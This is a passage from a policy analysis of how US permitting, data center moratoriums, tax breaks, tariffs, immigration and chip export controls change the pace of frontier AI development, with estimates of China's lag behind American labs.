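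The Justice Department sided with xAI in the NAACP's pollution suit, arguing that the company's work was vital to the military. In October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but denied its request to end it. On October 30 she also denied xAI's request to end the case, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" and so aren't exempt from the permit rules on that ground. She has not decided whether to shut them down. On November 30 the government asked to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

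By then the company had 69 temporary turbines in Southaven. It says it will remove them by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). Regulators gave some of the temporary units five more months because the permanent turbines were late, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). xAI already had its permit, which had taken less than two months, and was waiting for equipment.

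Colossus 2 is now the largest known AI data center, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. It hasn't put xAI at the frontier, since none of the company's models had set a record on Epoch's index by June 2026. Building it quickly may still help a leading lab, because SpaceX's AI division sells computing capacity to Anthropic.

### Opposition that Washington can't remove

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to halt new large data centers. For up to a year, the state will not issue discretionary environmental permits to sites using 50 MW or more unless it had already judged the application complete, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). State legislators had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20 MW threshold. It was on its way to Hochul's desk in early December, according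 to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

New York's pause affects little computing capacity today. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, gives figures from the research company Cleanview:

| State | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 17,378 MW | 36,406 MW |
| Texas | 7,036 MW | 98,633 MW |
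| New York | 205 MW | 9,797 MW |

In theory, developers could replace all of New York's planned capacity by building a tenth more in Texas. The risk to frontier AI development is that many places restrict data centers at once. Legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict them by July, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), although Maine's governor vetoed a statewide freeze. Most of the restrictions in force are local. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In North Carolina alone, more than 30 local governments have adopted pauses since February, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*.

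*Trump Calls for Rapid Expansion of AI Data Centers*, published by tdefender, cites a Data Center Watch count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition delayed or blocked in the first quarter of 2026. The count includes both short delays and cancellations, and a developer who loses one site may build on another. Even so, finding new land and starting another grid application take time, and the best sites are those with power nearby.

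Trump's permitting order does not let developers bypass a county's zoning vote, and the White House's plan for federal AI law would leave zoning to the states. Developers have had more success with legal challenges, which led several local governments to rescind or replace their pauses on data center development, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026).

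Federal deregulation may even add to the opposition, because weaker pollution rules leave people with few protections other than refusing projects locally. Only one in three Americans approve of the fast pace of data center construction, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Memphis shows that opposition can grow when residents learn about a power plant only after it is running.

### Is power or chips the limit?

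Suppose permitting reform lets every data center open three months earlier. If power is the limit and installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year, there will be about 26% more of it at any given date (2.5^0.25 ≈ 1.26). If chips are the limit, the finished buildings will stand partly empty and the gain will be close to zero.

The table uses the earlier formula to convert these gains into time for a lab whose training compute grows fivefold a year, assuming the lab gets the same percentage increase as the industry.

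| Situation | Extra compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Power is the limit at every site | 26% | 52 days |
| Power is the limit, but spare chips allow only 10% more compute | 10% | 22 days |
| Power is the limit, but only a tenth of capacity opens early | 2.6% | 6 days |
| Chips are the limit | About 0% | About 0 days |

If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as installed compute, the first row would show the full three months. The effect of federal reform alone is closer to the third row, because many sites need no major federal review.

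The evidence for a power limit is strongest in particular regions. The grid operator PJM forecasts that its peak demand will rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of those gigawatts. In *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*, published on Mondaq, economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive call electricity the prime constraint, but they compare it with land and water, not with chips.

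Across the industry, chips look scarcer than power. In November 2026 Epoch AI wrote that demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply. This isn't conclusive, because buyers can order chips before they have power for them, but a severe power shortage should eventually leave chips unsold or in storage.

Growth rates also suggest that at least the biggest builders have kept up with the demand for power. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity they need grows only about 1.8-fold (2.5/1.4). The power capacity of the largest single data center has grown faster, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year.

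The country also has spare electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, with the upper figure equal to about 5% of average US generating capacity. A Duke University report cited by the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the grid could take on roughly 100 gigawatts of new demand in the near term without new power plants or lines, if data centers cut their use during the few hours when demand peaks.

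OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. If chip production speeds up to meet this demand, power could soon become a tighter limit than chip supply, and the reforms now under way would matter more than they do today.

### Going around the grid

The case for deregulation is strongest for data center construction, because a lab can't add computing capacity without physical infrastructure such as substations. The Institute for Progress argues that staying at the frontier will probably require five-gigawatt clusters within five years, and doubts that the United States can build them fast enough.

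Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that as projects take longer to deliver, investors commit more slowly and compute grows less each year. By that reasoning, faster approvals could raise the growth rate of compute as well as move dates forward once. But data center permits can't shorten the years it takes to expand chip production, and a reform that leaves the slowest step unchanged may not persuade anyone to invest sooner.

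The main reply is that developers can build their own gas plants instead of waiting for the grid. A gas plant for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $3.5 billion, while a five-gigawatt data center costs about $150 billion, or $30 billion per gigawatt, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. The plant therefore adds about 12% to the cost. A lab with a fixed budget would get that much less compute and fall behind by about 25 days, far less than the years it would wait for a connection. The actual penalty is smaller, because the lab would also have to pay for grid power.

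RAND's less favorable estimate is that energy infrastructure for a gigawatt site costs about as much as building the data center. The chips and other equipment still cost more than both. Brookfield expects the buildings and power supply to take up 30% of the budget at Paducah. If half of that went on energy, energy would make up 15% of the total, equal to about five weeks of compute growth.

This workaround has obstacles besides cost. A developer who stops waiting for a grid connection has to wait for turbines instead, and each new order makes that wait longer. The developer also needs an air permit, so the Clean Air Act changes may speed up construction over the next few years more than grid reform will, but they can't speed up turbine deliveries.

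Labs may also be able to avoid putting so much power in one place. In October 2025 Epoch AI described how a ten-gigawatt training run could use about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, although it expected companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Splitting up a run would let a lab use smaller pockets of spare grid capacity, and no single county could stop it, but the lab would need permission from a dozen communities instead of one.

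## Tax breaks, public money, tariffs and immigration

A data center with land, permits and power still needs chips, which usually cost more than everything else on the site. Governments can make chips cheaper or more expensive without changing any AI rules, and immigration policy affects who is available to use them. The Trump administration cut taxes on equipment and announced public money for AI research, but it also raised tariffs, charged employers for hiring foreign workers and asked Congress to reduce science budgets.

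### How immediate expensing works

When a company buys servers, it normally deducts the cost from its taxable profit over several years. Immediate expensing, also called bonus depreciation, lets it deduct the full cost in the first year. The total deduction is the same, but the company pays its tax later.

From 2018 to 2022, Congress let companies immediately deduct the full cost of equipment. The deduction then began to shrink, and was scheduled to fall to 40% of the cost in 2025 and 20% in 2026, leaving only ordinary depreciation from 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, permanently restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after January 19, 2025 (IRS, 2026).

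A $10 billion data center that opens in 2027 might include $7 billion of servers and networking and $3 billion of buildings and power. If, for simplicity, only the $7 billion qualifies for expensing, deducting it at the 21% corporate tax rate saves $1.47 billion. Without expensing, the company would follow the ordinary depreciation schedule for computers, set out in ustax.tools' *MACRS 5-Year Property*.

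| Tax year | Share deducted on the ordinary schedule | Tax saved on the ordinary schedule | Tax saved with expensing | Extra cash the company holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $294 million | $1,470 million | $1,176 million |
| 2 | 32% | $470 million | $0 | $706 million |
| 3 | 19.2% | $282 million | $0 | $423 million |
| 4 | 11.52% | $169 million | $0 | $254 million |
| 5 | 11.52% | $169 million | $0 | $85 million |
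| 6 | 5.76% | $85 million | $0 | $0 |

In effect, the government lends the company about $1.2 billion interest-free, and the company repays it over five years. If the company would otherwise pay 8% a year for capital, the loan is worth about $180 million, or 1.8% of the cost of the data center. If a lab's compute grows fivefold a year, buying compute 1.8% more cheaply puts it about four days ahead.

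The loan is worth more to a company that is short of cash and growing quickly, because each year's new loan is larger than the repayments on the old ones. If capital spending grows 1.8-fold a year, the rate the four largest cloud companies plan for 2026, the extra cash levels off at about $780 million for every $10 billion spent. Spending all of it on more data centers would add 7.8% to compute and bring progress forward by 17 days.

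Both figures hold only if the company has enough taxable profit to use the deduction. The deduction goes to the owner of the chips, not to a lab that rents them. Anthropic leases nearly all its computing capacity, so it gains only if the owners pass on some of the tax saving.

### How much extra investment follows

Economists usually estimate the effect through the "user cost" of equipment, which is what it would cost to rent for a year, counting tax, wear and the return investors require. The Congressional Research Service found that the 2025 law cut this cost by 2.5% for corporate equipment. Past studies suggest that investment rises by 0.3% to 0.9% for each 1% fall in user cost. At the midpoint of 0.6%, companies would buy 1.5% more equipment, which would save a lab three days. The service expects total business investment to rise by 0.7% to 2%.

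The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It estimates that permanent expensing, together with easier deductions for research and interest, will raise investment in 2035 by 1.5%.

Jonathan Hartley, writing for the think tank FREOPP, argues that full expensing could be among the most growth-promoting tax policies. He bases this on a study of the 2017 tax cuts that he wrote with Joshua Rauh and Kevin Hassett, who directs Trump's National Economic Council. The Congressional Research Service doubts their result because they seem to have misjudged the tax change for power plants and similar structures. They calculated that the user cost of these structures fell by 10%, whereas the service's model shows it rising by 1% because regulated utilities lost expensing. Even if investment responded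 five times as strongly as the service's midpoint, labs would gain only about 16 days.

The timing of the AI boom is also evidence against the idea that expensing drives it. Data center construction took off at the end of 2023, according to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). The tax break began phasing out that year and shrank again in 2024, but companies that expected huge returns from AI kept building.

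The Wall Street Journal's *Cash Windfall From Trump's Tax Law Is Starting to Show Up* reports an estimate by the research firm Zion that the law would save 369 large companies $148 billion in cash taxes, mostly for 2025. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft would get 38% of that, or about $56 billion, which equals 14% of their capital spending that year. If they had spent it all on extra AI compute, they would have gained about a month.

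The tax breaks in the July 2025 law almost certainly didn't speed up frontier AI development that year. The companies had plenty of cash, and while chips are scarce, giving every buyer more money mostly raises the price, so some of the tax break goes to chip suppliers such as Nvidia. Cash is tighter at Alphabet and Meta now, so the effect may grow, but most of any extra capacity the law caused won't open until mid-2027 or later.

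Borrowing makes the tax treatment more generous. A company that borrows to buy chips can deduct both the chips and the interest, so its effective tax rate can fall below zero. Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center calculated a rate of minus 46% for debt-financed AI computing, according to *KI-Rechenzentren auf Pump*, an article on the German stock market site aktiencheck.de. At that rate, an investment that earns just enough to satisfy its backers would return 7.3% after tax if it returned 5% before tax. This tax treatment encourages the kind of borrowing that worries the Bank of England, and a crash could delay AI development by far more time than expensing saves.

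### Would repeal slow AI down?

Several senators want to take expensing away from data centers. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that a bill by Senator Mark Warner would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. By 2034 the bill would be losing revenue, because it mainly makes companies pay the same tax earlier.

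Their central estimate assumes that the bill would affect $65 billion of investment in 2027. That looks low compared with the roughly $740 billion that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend in 2026, even after excluding spending on buildings, foreign sites and computers that don't run AI. The effect on revenue could be several times larger, but the effect per dollar of investment would be the same, so repeal would set a lab back by roughly the four days it gains from expensing.

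Lautz and his colleagues also warn that investment would move overseas. That would affect American jobs and tax revenue, but a lab can train a model in Norway or Canada, so frontier development would slow only if foreign sites were more expensive or took longer to build.

Whether expensing is a subsidy is mostly a separate question from whether it affects the pace of AI. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* says it isn't a subsidy, because it removes a penalty on investment and any business can use it. The Senate Democrats' paper calls it unnecessary because data centers would get built without it. Both can be true, but if the Democrats are right, expensing barely affects the pace of AI, and Cato's case for it has to rest on fairness between industries and its effects on the wider economy.

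New taxes could slow AI labs more than repealing existing tax breaks would. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal for a 10% tax on data centers' gross revenue. If operators passed the full tax on to customers, compute would cost 11% more and labs would fall behind by 24 days. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax committee in 2027, has drafted a similar tax but has not set the rate. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) says Congress is more likely to pass parts of Wyden's draft, such as the loss of expensing, than all of it. Trump could veto any of these measures.

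State tax breaks get less attention than federal expensing but are worth more per data center. Epoch AI notes in its cost model of a one-gigawatt site that most states exempt the equipment from sales tax, and Fortune (2026) reports that states have lost billions in revenue. A 6% sales tax on the $7 billion of equipment in the example would be $420 million, more than twice the value of federal expensing. If only one state charged the tax, developers would build elsewhere, but if every state did, labs would lose about nine days.

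Another federal tax break, for investment in poor rural areas, becomes more generous in January 2027. More than 100 data center projects might qualify, according to Infobae's *Más de 100 centros de datos rurales en Estados Unidos* (2026), but Microsoft, Meta and Amazon say they don't use it.

### Public money

Direct federal spending on AI is tiny compared with the tax breaks. The best-known program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes work in many areas, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid, nuclear weapons parts and decades of telescope data.

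| Federal support | Amount | Equivalent in the four companies' 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (2025) | Up to $0.8 billion | 9 hours |
| Genesis Mission commitments announced in July 2026 | Over $5 billion | 2.5 days |
| Government stake in Intel (2025) | $8.9 billion | 4 days |
| All federal income tax breaks for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 | $68.9 billion | 34 days |

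The last row adds up company figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), reported in Common Dreams' *Largest US Corporations Paid Lowest-Ever Tax Rate in 2025* (2026). ITEP counts everything that takes a company's tax below the 21% rate, so the total includes breaks unrelated to AI or the 2025 law.

Very little of the Genesis money pays for frontier training. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects that the Energy Department chose in July, national laboratories lead 87 and companies lead only 19, according to GovConWire. The National Science Foundation is putting $380 million into 20 automated laboratories. Companies and other partners have also committed more than $800 million to the mission, including computing credits and access to AI models, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

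Much of the early money for Genesis wasn't new either. IFP found that most of it came from the Energy Department's regular budget, some of it from work the department was already funding. Genesis may well speed up science, and one of its programs aims to improve AI chips, but a discovery in chip materials typically takes many years to reach a factory.

The defense contracts were worth up to $200 million for each lab. Anthropic took in that much every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. A military customer can bring a lab prestige and access to officials, but a contract of that size doesn't cover the cost of a frontier model.

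Subsidies for chip factories target a scarcer input. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build these factories in the United States. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of earlier awards to Intel into a government stake of about 10% in the company. Intel got no more money than it had already been promised, but with fewer conditions. Intel makes few of the chips that frontier labs train on, so the deal could help frontier AI development only if Intel became a serious alternative to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

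The 2025 tax law may do more for chip supply than the Intel stake. It lets manufacturers deduct the full cost of a new factory building at once. This cuts the user cost of such buildings by 15.5%, the largest reduction for any asset the Congressional Research Service studied. If investment responds at the midpoint of the estimated range, spending on factory buildings would rise by about 9%. But machines account for most of the cost of a chip plant, and the Tax Policy Center expects little long-run effect because the break is temporary. A plant started because of the law would probably add little to chip supply before 2029 or 2030.

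### Tariffs

Tariffs could easily have cancelled the benefit of expensing. If a 25% tariff applied to all $7 billion of equipment in the example, the data center would cost 17.5% more. A lab with a fixed budget would then fall behind by 37 days, about nine times the time it gains from expensing.

The administration avoided most of this by making exceptions. It exempted servers and chips from the broad tariffs of April 2025 within days of announcing them. When it put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026, it left out those imported for American data centers.

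Builders had less protection from tariffs on other materials. In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on steel, aluminum and many copper products to 50%, and data centers use all three in their frames, cables and electrical equipment. If this made buildings and power systems 10% more expensive, the whole data center would cost 3% more. That is equivalent to a delay of about a week, which is more than the gain from expensing. The 10% is a guess, and companies that had already signed fixed-price contracts would pay the higher prices only on their next project.

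A tariff can also cause a longer delay than its cost suggests. If a supplier of electrical transformers responds by sending its limited output elsewhere, a finished data center may sit without power for months. Tariffs might encourage more production in the United States over a decade or so, but that would be too late for a lab that needs a transformer next year.

### Visas and research budgets

In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a skilled worker outside the United States. The fee didn't apply to people already in the country and changing their status, such as foreign students finishing a degree. Labs recruit many researchers from American universities, so they could avoid the fee for a large share of their hires.

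Frontier labs could also afford the fee. A lab that brought in 500 researchers from abroad in a year would pay $50 million, about 0.4% of what Anthropic spends annually on computing for research and its own use. Even taking all of that from the compute budget would cause a delay of only about a day. Universities and start-ups would find the fee much harder to pay.

Losing the researchers would set a lab back more than paying the fee. On the earlier estimate, a lab is delayed by about a day for every 1% of its researchers' time it loses. If immigration policy left it with 10% fewer researchers, the delay would be around 12 days, or longer if the missing people were the ones with the best ideas. The lab could reduce the loss by hiring them in London or Toronto. Some might join a foreign competitor, which would narrow the American lead without slowing AI worldwide.

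Of these policies, cuts to research funding would take the longest to affect frontier AI development. In its *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy asks for $7.14 billion for its Office of Science, down 13% from $8.25 billion in 2026. That office pays for much of the basic physics and computing research that Genesis depends on.

Congress may refuse. The administration asked for a 7% cut for 2026, according to the physics news service AIP, but Congress gave the office $10 million more than the year before. Officials can also do damage without Congress. Representative Deborah Ross told a hearing that the administration had terminated billions of dollars in grants and fired "world-class scientists".

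A student who loses a place in a doctoral program in 2026 would have finished around 2031 or 2032. Losing such students may hardly affect the pace of progress if AI systems are doing most of the research at frontier labs by then. But it could matter more than any tax break if progress depends on new ideas that current methods can't produce, and nobody would be able to trace the resulting delay to a 2026 budget decision.

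### How large could a national project be?

All these policies only slightly change what companies would do anyway. A government determined to reach AGI could instead run the project itself. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program for AGI like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a project might achieve. They assumed that the US government would pool private companies' computing power and spend 0.8% of national income, or about $244 billion a year, the same share as the Apollo moon program at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at half that share.

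Their calculation runs in three steps:

- Spend $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, with chips improving 1.3-fold a year per dollar. At the price of Nvidia's H100 in 2025, that buys about 1.7×10^22 operations per second.
- Run all the chips for 100 days. Assume that they achieve 40% of their peak speed, and double the result because training can use less precise arithmetic.
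- The total is 1.2×10^29 operations.

A second estimate, based on Nvidia's sales to American buyers, gave about 27 million H100 equivalents and 3×10^29 operations. Berg and Ho's final estimate was roughly 2×10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That would be 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote, and about two years ahead of the trend. They thought the 7.4 gigawatts needed for the run would be available if the government gave the project priority, for example by using the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity.

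Private spending has since overtaken the budget in this scenario. Three years of spending at Apollo's rate would total $732 billion, about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026 alone. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* cites a forecast that the largest cloud companies will spend $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI expects to have more electric power available that year than the national project would have needed. Some of the companies' money goes to ordinary cloud services and to sites abroad, but they are still spending at a scale that Berg and Ho thought would require a national effort.

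Yet no known training run is close to 2×10^29 operations, and even Grok 4's used 400 times fewer. If training compute grew fivefold a year from there, the industry would reach 2×10^29 in early 2029. Berg and Ho's project would put nearly all of the companies' chips into a single run for 100 days. Companies now split those chips among rival labs, customers and thousands of experiments.

A government could add more by controlling the chips than by providing money. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the chips would by itself multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, bringing the project forward by about a year. Another $244 billion a year would raise the four companies' spending by a third, which would save about two months at most, and less if chip factories couldn't keep up.

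The year gained from pooling would be hard to repeat. If the government took chips away from paying customers, the labs would lose the revenue that finances the next round of data centers. To keep compute growing, taxpayers would have to replace private investment that already amounts to about 2.4% of national income, three times Apollo's share. The project would also have no domestic rival pushing it to move quickly, though fear of China might have the same effect.

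Berg and Ho also caution that a government might take such a step only in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips. They add that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time however many chips are available.

So far, the political will has been much weaker than in their scenario. The Energy Department has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, but the $5 billion committed to Genesis is about 2% of one year of spending at Apollo's rate. According to IFP, Trump's 2027 budget contained no direct request for Genesis.

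## Chip export controls, and what China and Europe show

Most of the policies described so far would change a lab's compute by a few percent. With export controls on chips, the US government is trying to reduce a whole country's supply several-fold. If any policy has changed the pace of frontier AI by a year or more, it should be this one. Some officials who want fewer rules for American labs also want to expand these controls, even though they are a form of regulation.

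### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. A company needs a license to send an advanced AI chip to China, and BIS can refuse it. The requirement also covers chips made abroad with American technology, including those from the Taiwanese factories that make most of Nvidia's AI chips. Export law can cover technology as well as goods, and in June 2026 officials used it against Anthropic's models.

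BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the limit for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area is 1,600. The H100's TPP is almost ten times that.

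The US government imposed the first broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a license for the H20 too. It relented in July, but Chinese regulators then restricted purchases to favor domestic chips.

The Trump administration loosened the controls further that December, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed such sales case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Baker McKenzie notes that exporters must certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient. IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to one million chips, with about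 four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. Actual sales could be lower, since China could refuse these chips as it refused the H20.

### Smuggling and overseas rental

Chinese companies also get chips that BIS never approved. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the cases in indictments and news reports and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips by the end of 2025. In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China.

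For their first estimate, the researchers assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion, and allowed for chips that never reached China. They based a second estimate on the number of black-market sellers and how much each one sold. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total compute.

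That estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Renting them was generally legal. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller shipped nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could use one in Malaysia over the internet.

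BIS reversed that position in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned companies. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

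Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would need about 50 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Without a license, Chinese labs can legally rent enough compute for experiments but not for a frontier model. Splitting the work across linked data centers doesn't avoid the limit, because they count as one.

Enforcement depends on what sellers know about their customers. A data center might rent to a local firm that secretly works for a Chinese lab. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects exporters to keep records of how data centers check their customers' ownership, and to treat missing information as a warning sign. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS's earlier support for a bill giving it power over remote access suggests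 it thought it lacked that power.

The same rule added a new set of controls and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's plan for licensing chip exports worldwide, which the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing.

### Turning the chip gap into time

IFP's report on Blackwell chips projected that in 2026 American companies would produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's flagship at the time, and China would produce the equivalent of 167,000. If a quarter of the American-designed chips went to other countries, the United States would add the equivalent of 5.17 million B300s, or 31 times as much compute as China. If smugglers took another 4% of American production, or about 276,000, China's total would rise to 443,000 and the ratio would fall to about 11.

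The other scenarios assumed that Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a chip with half the computing power of the B300. The table converts IFP's ratios into time using the earlier formula, ln(ratio)/ln(growth).

| Scenario for 2026 | US compute added, relative to China's | Gap if compute grows 5-fold a year | Gap if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 31 times | 26 months | 45 months |
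| No exports, but smuggling continues | 11 times | 18 months | 32 months |
| Moderate exports | 4 times | 10 months | 18 months |
| Large exports, with chip supply fixed | 1.7 times | 4 months | 7 months |

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, rounds the second ratio to 10 and the last to about 2. Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A, so IFP's export scenarios didn't happen as described. He did allow sales of the H200. If China could buy as many of those as it wanted, IFP estimated, the American advantage would be between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

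These ratios count only the chips each country adds in one year. The gap in installed compute is smaller, about fivefold in IFP's 2025 estimate, which equals one year of growth at the faster rate. The AI Futures Project expected each country's share to stay about the same through 2027.

A single training run also uses only part of a country's compute. American chips serve customers around the world and are split among several rival labs. Epoch AI notes that China's chips are also split among developers, which makes large-scale training harder. At the end of 2025, xAI had roughly a third as much compute as all of China, and it still wasn't setting records. A Chinese lab could stay close to the frontier by putting a large share of its chips into one good model, though it would have fewer left for experiments and customers.

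Lower spending seems to account for more of the gap than export controls do, although the two aren't fully separate, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants may spend less. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies do. If compute grows fivefold a year, the higher price amounts to a delay of 3.5 months and the lower spending to one of about 10 months.

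Deregulating chip exports to China could help Chinese labs catch up and also slow the American labs that set the pace. If factories can't increase production, every chip sold to China is one that another customer can't have. In IFP's scenario of large exports and fixed supply, China takes 28% of American chip production. With 28% fewer chips, American labs would be delayed by about 2.5 months. Exporting one million H200s would use less than 4% of IFP's projected production and delay American labs by about nine days.

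### How far Chinese models trail

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares these models with the best publicly available closed ones. For each model, Raschka looked for the first day a closed model reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 only because no better open model had come out in the meantime. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy far more advanced chips than Moonshot can, so access to chips doesn't determine how individual labs rank.

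Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on the ECI since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models from any country have been four months behind on average since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

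Benchmarks with public questions may make trailing developers look closer to the frontier than they are. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, where developers can't see the questions. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found only a 2.7% difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models, but a gap of a few percent can take months to close.

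American labs also have stronger models in private, so their real lead is probably longer.

### Why the lag is shorter than the chip gap

If compute were all that mattered, a fivefold gap would put Chinese labs a year behind. Software shortens the lag because Chinese labs can use methods others have already discovered. If they get every software improvement immediately, and software improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the lag is ln(5) / (ln(5) + ln(10)) years, or about five months. If software improves only threefold a year, the lag is about seven months. Both results are close to the measured lags, but the calculation uses national totals. The lag would also be longer if the best methods work well only at large scale.

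Much of this knowledge spreads openly, through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and open-weight models that anyone can study. Labs that are behind also learn from a release that an approach works, so they can use less compute on ones that don't.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a more direct form of copying. It saves the copying lab some of the compute that the first lab spent on trial and error. It works best for skills that show up in the answers, which may be one reason Chinese models do worse on private tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that many observers believe Chinese labs rely on distillation, but several of the labs deny it.

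Researchers who return from the United States also bring knowledge with them. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research showing that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much. A lab that is catching up may benefit more from a few well-informed people than from a large workforce.

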